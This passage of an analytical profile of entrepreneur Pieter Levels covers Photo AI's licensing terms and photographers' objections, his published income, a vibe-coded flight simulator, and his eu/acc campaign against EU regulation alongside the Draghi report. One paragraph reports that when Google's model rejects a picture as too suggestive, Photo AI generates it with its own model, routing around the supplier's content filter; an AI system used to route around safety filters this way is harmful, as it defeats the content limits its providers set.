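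Under the 2024 terms, customers own the pictures they make, but Photo AI gets a permanent, irrevocable licence to publish, modify and sublicense both those pictures and the photos they upload. Avatar AI also raises a question for people who never used it. It ran on the same model as Lensa, and when Lensa became popular, artists asked how it used other people's work, as It's Nice That's *The creative community responds to Lensa AI, the “magic avatar” generator* reported.

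Photographers objected to the idea, and Levels's slogan, "fire your photographer", probably made them more hostile. A portrait photographer writing for Digital Camera World called Photo AI "a crime against creatives". She argued that customers pay photographers for their knowledge of light and their ability to make people relax, and that software can't replace either.

In reply, Levels told PetaPixel that a shoot costs $250 to $1,500 and produces 75 to 100 photos, so 1,000 AI photos for $29 are equivalent to about ten shoots and 100 to 500 times cheaper. This comparison treats every AI photo as equal to a photographer's, but according to Photo AI's own FAQ, three in four were good enough and one in ten was exceptional. If only the exceptional ones count, an assumption that favours photographers, $29 buys 100 photos, or about one shoot, and is still 9 to 52 times cheaper.

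It is less clear whether Photo AI has taken much work from photographers. Inside Imaging joked that if Levels's numbers were right, he was taking $6.4 million a month from them. That figure assumes every customer would otherwise have paid a hundred times as much for a real shoot, but many people who want a better dating profile would never have hired a photographer. The magazine also doubted the product itself. It could confirm only two of the publications on the site's "seen on" list and couldn't arrange a test.

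The argument has since shifted to larger companies. In January 2026, PetaPixel's *Evoto Alienated Photographers By Releasing a Tool Designed to Replace Them* described a similar backlash against Evoto, which sold editing software to photographers while testing an AI headshot generator. Fstoppers' *Did Evoto Betray Photographers With Their New Software?* argued that photographers should be angrier at Google, whose tools could already make professional headshots for free.

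### Suppliers and rivals in 2026

Free headshots are a threat to Photo AI too. Its main model is now Hyper Realism, which @levelsio describes in *What AI model do you use?* as Photo AI's own. Other models handle video, voices and enlarging pictures. Photo AI has also expanded beyond portraits. Customers can make talking videos and 3D models, restore old photos, show a shop's clothes on a model or invent an "AI influencer".

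The second model for generating people is Google's Nano Banana Pro, which came out in November 2025. In *Nano Banana Pro image generator on Photo AI*, @levelsio advertises it as less restricted than in Gemini, Google's own app. Google still rejects pictures it considers too suggestive, and Levels can't change that. Photo AI then makes the picture with Hyper Realism instead and charges the lower price, as @levelsio explains in *I generated a photo with Nano Banana Pro*. Customers still get their picture, but this also means that Photo AI makes some pictures Google considers too suggestive.

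Changing models can upset customers who were happy with the old one. Around the time of the Google release, Sandra, a regular user who needed photos for her business, complained that only the two current models were left. She wrote that the new pictures made her look older and barely resembled her, and she asked for the previous version back. One complaint doesn't show how common this was, but it shows that a sudden model change can leave subscribers with pictures that no longer look like them.

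Levels's finances look much healthier than they did after the 2022 price rise. His *Is Photo AI for sale?*, from about 2025, gives profit margins of 75 to 90%, compared with at most 33% on an Avatar AI order after the increase. He was willing to sell Photo AI for the right price but was in no hurry. He still depends on suppliers. In June 2026 he posted that he had replaced about 30 software subscriptions with larger bills from three suppliers. The post mentions $10,000 a month without making clear whether that is the total or the amount for each supplier, so the annual cost could be $120,000 or $360,000.

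Google both supplies Levels and competes with him, and the leading image model changes every few months. The programmer Willison notes that ChatGPT's image feature brought in 100 million new users in a week in March 2025, before Google's Nano Banana models overtook it. Toback (2026) judged in *A New Top Banana* that OpenAI had regained the lead by April 2026 with ChatGPT Images 2.0. Levels can add whichever model is best, but his customers can also go straight to its maker. He can still offer them the convenience of ready-made photo shoots and tools for particular jobs.

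Small developers can offer that too. DatePhotos.AI, which makes dating app pictures from 5 to 20 casual photos, launched on the directory Awesome Indie on 23 September 2026. It came tenth of 21 products that day, and its page showed 63 views and no upvotes. Levels had started Avatar AI with little more than a payment link, but thousands of people were already reading his posts.

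## An audience on X: published income, a browser game and a campaign against EU rules

Levels had a few thousand Twitter followers when he shared the first Nomad List spreadsheet in 2014. By June 2026 he had about 890,000 on the service, now called X. X pays popular users, and in August 2026 Levels reported a record of about $25,000 for the month.

### Building in public

Most of this audience came to watch him build in public, which means posting progress, failures and income while making and running a product. Levels has done this since the 12-startup challenge. He posts almost daily, and not only about business. Within five days in August 2026 he covered a coffee machine, pesticides on blueberries, day trading and helicopter design. In the same period he posted a chart of the best and worst value cities, drawn from Nomads.com data, which promoted the site without looking much like an advertisement.

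The posts bring in customers directly and also lead to invitations that bring in more. Photo AI first passed $100,000 in a month in August 2024. In a post that Indie Hackers reproduced, Levels linked the new users to the hype from his interview with Fridman and added that many people had bought discounted annual plans. Annual payments count in full in the month they arrive, so part of that month's record income covered later months.

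Levels blames his posts about sales for a supplier raising the price of Avatar AI's training, but being known may also have helped him persuade Replicate to offer the same service.

The best-known part of the habit is the income list in his X profile. The table compares the June 2026 list with earlier figures for the same products, converted to monthly amounts.

| Source | June 2026, per month | Earlier figure, per month |
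|---|---|---|
| Photo AI | $100,000 | $132,000 (reported by PPC Land) |
| Remote OK | $44,000 | about $117,000 (late 2021) |
| Vibe Jam | $39,000 | no figure |
| Interior AI | $35,000 | $40,000–50,000 (2024) |
| Merchandise and X | $14,000 | no figure |
| Nomads.com | $10,000 | about $57,000 (February 2022) |
| Total | $242,000 | |

These amounts are revenue, before computing, software and other costs. Photo AI and Interior AI together bring in about 56% of the total.

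All four older products earn less than they once did. Remote OK makes little more than a third of its pandemic income, and Nomads.com less than a fifth. These declines are a decent reason for Levels to keep launching new products, and they show that income from an automated website can fall over time.

In June 2026 Levels also said that his investments now earn more than his products. If so, the list leaves out the larger part of his income, and he can withstand failures that would put most of the people who study his method out of business.

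### A flight simulator made by describing it

On 22 February 2025 Levels started making a browser-based flight simulator. He explains in *fly.pieter.com, my first vibecoded flight simulator which reached $1M ARR* that he was tired of waiting for Microsoft Flight Simulator to load and install updates, and wanted to see whether AI could make a game. He used vibe coding, which means describing software to an AI model that writes most of the code, and did most of it live on X.

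Levels built the first version of the game in 30 minutes, according to 404 Media's *This Game Created by AI 'Vibe Coding' Makes $50,000 a Month*, or in three hours, according to SarkariForms' *Man Uses AI, Builds $1 Million Business in Just 17 Days*. He used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Three.js, a library for drawing 3D scenes in a browser.

Adding multiplayer was harder. Levels got several planes into the same sky but couldn't work out how to register hits, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. A multiplayer dogfight needs a server to track each plane's position and determine who has been hit. With help from other X users, he built one using Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The server used WebSockets, connections that stay open so that it can keep sending each player the others' positions.

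Musk, who owns X and had 219 million followers at the time, noticed the game and posted that AI games were going to be huge. Levels responded by adding Mars to the game.

The game was free, and Levels sold advertising inside it as well as special aircraft. Avgeekery's *New Flight Simulator Made with AI Earns Creator $5,000 per Month* reported that it had made $38,000 in ten days and that a few players had paid thousands of dollars for a plane. It counted 17 advertisers and put the income from them at around $5,000 a month. That looks far too low for the total, but it makes sense as the price each advertiser paid:

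17 × $5,000 = $85,000 a month

This is very close to the figure of $87,000 a month that SarkariForms cites from Levels's X account. That figure also fits his claim to have reached $1 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) in 17 days. ARR is the current month's recurring income multiplied by 12, and 12 × $87,000 is about $1.04 million. Levels would have earned $1 million only if the advertisers had stayed for a year. By June 2026, his income list had no separate entry for the game.

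Reports of its peak audience differ even more. Dev.ua reported nearly 2,000 simultaneous players, and Avgeekery reported 17,000. The game was growing so fast that the two figures may be from different days.

Dev.ua found that the game lacked depth and had no mechanics of its own, and attributed this partly to the tools and partly to Levels's inexperience. 404 Media told readers in its headline that their own games probably wouldn't make this kind of money, and pointed to the huge following Levels already had.

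Levels's own history gives some support to his view that follower counts matter less than they used to. Nomad List took off when he had few followers, and most of his products failed even after he had many more.

But the flight simulator is a bad example for his side. Advertisers were paying for attention, which he could supply from the first day. Someone told Levels that posts about the game had collected over 100 million views. A person without an audience could have made the same game in the same half hour and had no attention to sell. An audience seems to guarantee that people will see a launch, but whether they then pay is a separate matter, except when attention is what is being sold.

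Levels followed the game with Vibe Jam, a contest for games made in the same way. By June 2026 it was his third-largest source of income, ahead of Interior AI. Contest income probably comes in bursts, so one month's figure may not be typical of the year.

The audience is also less secure than its size suggests, because Levels reaches nearly all of it through X, which decides what its users see. His blog's mailing list has about 13,200 people, roughly 1.5% of his following on X.

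### eu/acc

Since 2024 Levels has also used the account to campaign for lighter regulation and faster technological growth in Europe, under the name eu/acc, or European accelerationism. The name adapts e/acc, "effective accelerationism", an American movement whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible and oppose most attempts to slow it down.

The name eu/acc was in use before Levels says he founded the movement, so whether he started it depends on what counts as starting it. In *eu/acc AMA*, a 2025 question-and-answer session on Product Hunt, levelsio wrote that he had founded it after seeing data on Europe's decline around April 2024. *Can Marc Andreessen's e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?* (Smith, 2023) reported that Erik Kannike, an executive at an Estonian defence startup, was already trying to establish eu/acc in December 2023.

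Kannike's version was much milder. He thought the EU's AI Act gave companies useful clarity, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, was ultimately good, though clumsily applied. The investor Andreas Klinger, who also spoke for the movement, was mainly interested in a new type of company that could operate across all 27 member states. He told BeBeez that eu/acc was in informal talks with the European Commission about it. Levels had the largest audience and was the most hostile to regulation.

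The manifesto is a list of proposals that visitors to the movement's website submit and vote on. The first point on eu/acc's site would exempt businesses with annual revenue below €10 million from GDPR, the AI Act and VATMOSS, a system for paying sales tax on digital products sold across the EU. Other points go well beyond business law, including one that would make English the EU's primary language. A sympathetic founder commenting on Product Hunt's *eu/acc* page thought English should be secondary, since many people outside technology don't speak it.

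Levels begins his case with his own experience. Business students laughed when he said he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and people in Amsterdam later asked when he would get a real job. People abroad were excited and wanted to learn how he did it. When a commenter suggested that Europe's problem was cultural, he answered that the culture is hostile to business because regulation and taxes have removed the reward for starting a company.

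The laws Levels names can't explain why his classmates laughed, because he finished university in 2012, before any of them took effect. VATMOSS began in 2015, GDPR applied from 2018, and the others are newer still. They may well have made things worse since then.

### What Draghi took from it

Levels's largest claim for the campaign concerns Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, whom the Commission had asked for a report on Europe's competitiveness. On the day of its release in September 2024, Levels, in *My recommendations for mario draghi's EU competitiveness report*, wrote that Draghi had asked for his advice a few weeks earlier and that they had spoken on a call. He then set out seven recommendations which, he said, the report included:

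- exempt firms below €10 million in revenue from complex rules, including certain labour laws
- create a single type of company for the whole EU, the "European Inc."
- let people start one entirely online, without notaries or offices
- charge new businesses no corporate tax for three years
- tax stock options when the employee sells the shares, not when they exercise the option
- stop treating technology and AI as an enemy
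- teach coding and AI at every level of education

Indie Hackers' *Pieter Levels influences report on European competitiveness* also names him among the experts Draghi consulted. The call itself is plausible, but that does not establish whether his proposals are in the report.

*The future of European competitiveness* (2024) contains some of the ideas in a general form. Draghi agrees that EU rules burden small firms more in proportion to their size. He also recommends a voluntary "28th regime", a set of rules that innovative small and medium-sized companies could choose alongside the 27 national systems. This is close to the European Inc. But Klinger had also written to Draghi about a European company, so the resemblance doesn't show whose advice Draghi followed, if anyone's.

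Levels and Draghi differ much more on the exemption. Draghi makes six proposals for simplifying EU rules, and none would exempt firms below a revenue limit from entire laws. He wants the Commission to carry out its planned 25% cut in reporting duties and to cut them by up to 50% for small and medium-sized firms. He would also test new laws for their effect on such firms and postpone those that burden them too much. The Next Web (2024) summarised one of the report's suggestions as "regulation exceptions for startups and SMEs", which sounds more like Levels's proposal, but an exception to a reporting duty is much narrower than an exemption from GDPR.

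Draghi's team also received many other contributions. Soler (2024), in *Critics slam Mario Draghi's landmark EU competitiveness report as 'one-sided'*, counted 236 on the Commission's list, made in writing or in meetings. Being listed did not necessarily mean that the team had involved a contributor. The European Environmental Bureau was on the list but told Soler that Draghi's team had never involved it, although it had asked to meet them.

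In 2025 Levels went further, writing that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had "implemented" the report that January as the Competitiveness Compass. He added straight away that these were only reports and that the laws still had to change. The European Commission's *The Draghi report on EU competitiveness* describes the Compass as a roadmap for its next five years of work. Institut Montaigne's *Implementing the Draghi Report* (2026) tracked more than 560 recommendations and put the implementation rate at 30% almost two years after the Draghi report was published.

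### Should small firms be exempt?

The argument for an exemption is that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If complying with a law costs €50,000 a year in advice and paperwork, that is 10% of revenue for a firm making €500,000 and 0.1% for one making €50 million. Levels argues that regulation therefore protects the large companies it is supposed to restrain. He gives the example of Meta, which can train big AI models and survive a legal defeat that would put a startup out of business.

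Draghi's evidence supports part of this. *The future of European competitiveness* reports that about 80% of the items in the Commission's work programme matter to small and medium-sized firms, but only around half of its impact assessments cover those firms in any depth. The lobby group BusinessEurope found 169 duplicated requirements across 13 EU laws, and some of those requirements were inconsistent with one another.

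Levels tends to overstate the burden of EU rules, though. He told the Product Hunt audience that startups must register everything they do with AI, but the AI Act's registration duty is mainly for high-risk uses. He complained of reporting sales tax to 27 countries, but VATMOSS was designed to let a seller file one return in one country, although the seller still has to charge each country's rate. He also blames the Digital Markets Act, which applies only to very large platforms.

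The best objection to the exemption is that revenue is a poor measure of how much harm a firm can do. Levels's products bring in $242,000 a month, or about $2.9 million a year, so the exemption would easily cover him. Yet he has trained AI models on the faces of tens of thousands of people. GDPR lets people demand that a company delete their data. If Photo AI were exempt, someone whose pictures a stranger had uploaded would lose the right to have it delete them.

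EU law already exempts small firms from some rules, depending on what they do. Under GDPR, companies with fewer than 250 employees needn't keep records of their data processing unless they process personal data regularly, handle sensitive information or create risks for people. Photo AI has no employees but would probably still have to keep these records. Taking a firm's activities into account seems more sensible than basing exemptions on revenue alone. A revenue limit would also give a firm earning €9.9 million a good reason to stop growing or split in two.

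Ben Griese, an American in the Product Hunt discussion, thought rules were good if they protected consumers and stopped companies from gaining too much power, and he suggested tightening them as companies grow. Levels agreed, though in the same discussion he had called for the immediate repeal of GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's two main laws on large platforms. He asks for both an exemption, which would favour small firms over Meta and Google, and repeal, which would free Meta and Google too. His argument about fixed costs supports only the exemption.

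The AI Act also requires less of most products than the campaign suggests. It bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or judging who gets credit. For an image generator like Photo AI, the main duty is to mark pictures as AI-made in a form that software can detect. Remote OK would face much heavier duties if it started using AI to rank applicants, and rightly so, because a bad ranking harms a job seeker just as much however many people run the site.

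The Act remains law in late 2026 and takes effect in stages. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. It also proposed extending the Act's concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones, much as Draghi had recommended for EU law in general. Both proposals move in Levels's direction, but by delaying and adjusting the Act.

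Levels has no plans to found a political party, which he said would be too much work. He prefers to publicise problems and take solutions to politicians who will listen.

### What Levels worries about in AI

Levels's recommendations to Draghi treat AI as an industry that Europe is missing out on. He mentions its use in diagnosing disease and in programming, and covers the dangers in one sentence, saying any technology can be used for good or bad. He doesn't mention catastrophic risk or job losses. He accuses the EU of sour grapes, saying it stops others from building what it can't build itself.

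His posts from August 2026 are less cheerful. In *The Dead Internet Theory could become real*, Levels describes how he used to search Reddit for the best outdoor camera and now asks an AI model. He worries that if everyone does this, people will stop writing the reviews and answers that models are trained on, while bots fill what is left of the forums with promotion. He wonders whether AI companies will end up buying products and reviewing them in warehouses, or sending humanoid robots backpacking through South East Asia to gather experience. He thinks the web will probably die and the companies will have to find their data elsewhere.

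If he is right, his own advice to launch products on forums such as Reddit is out of date. But Nomads.com has years of trips logged by real travellers, the kind of first-hand record he expects to become scarce.

On the same day, 8 August, Levels published a post titled "I'm deleting Claude", about Anthropic's AI model, and another about a prompt that had finally stopped Claude from becoming more unintelligible every day. Five days later he passed on a tip for using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to improve home wifi. His complaints look more like a customer's frustration with a product than a stand on AI.
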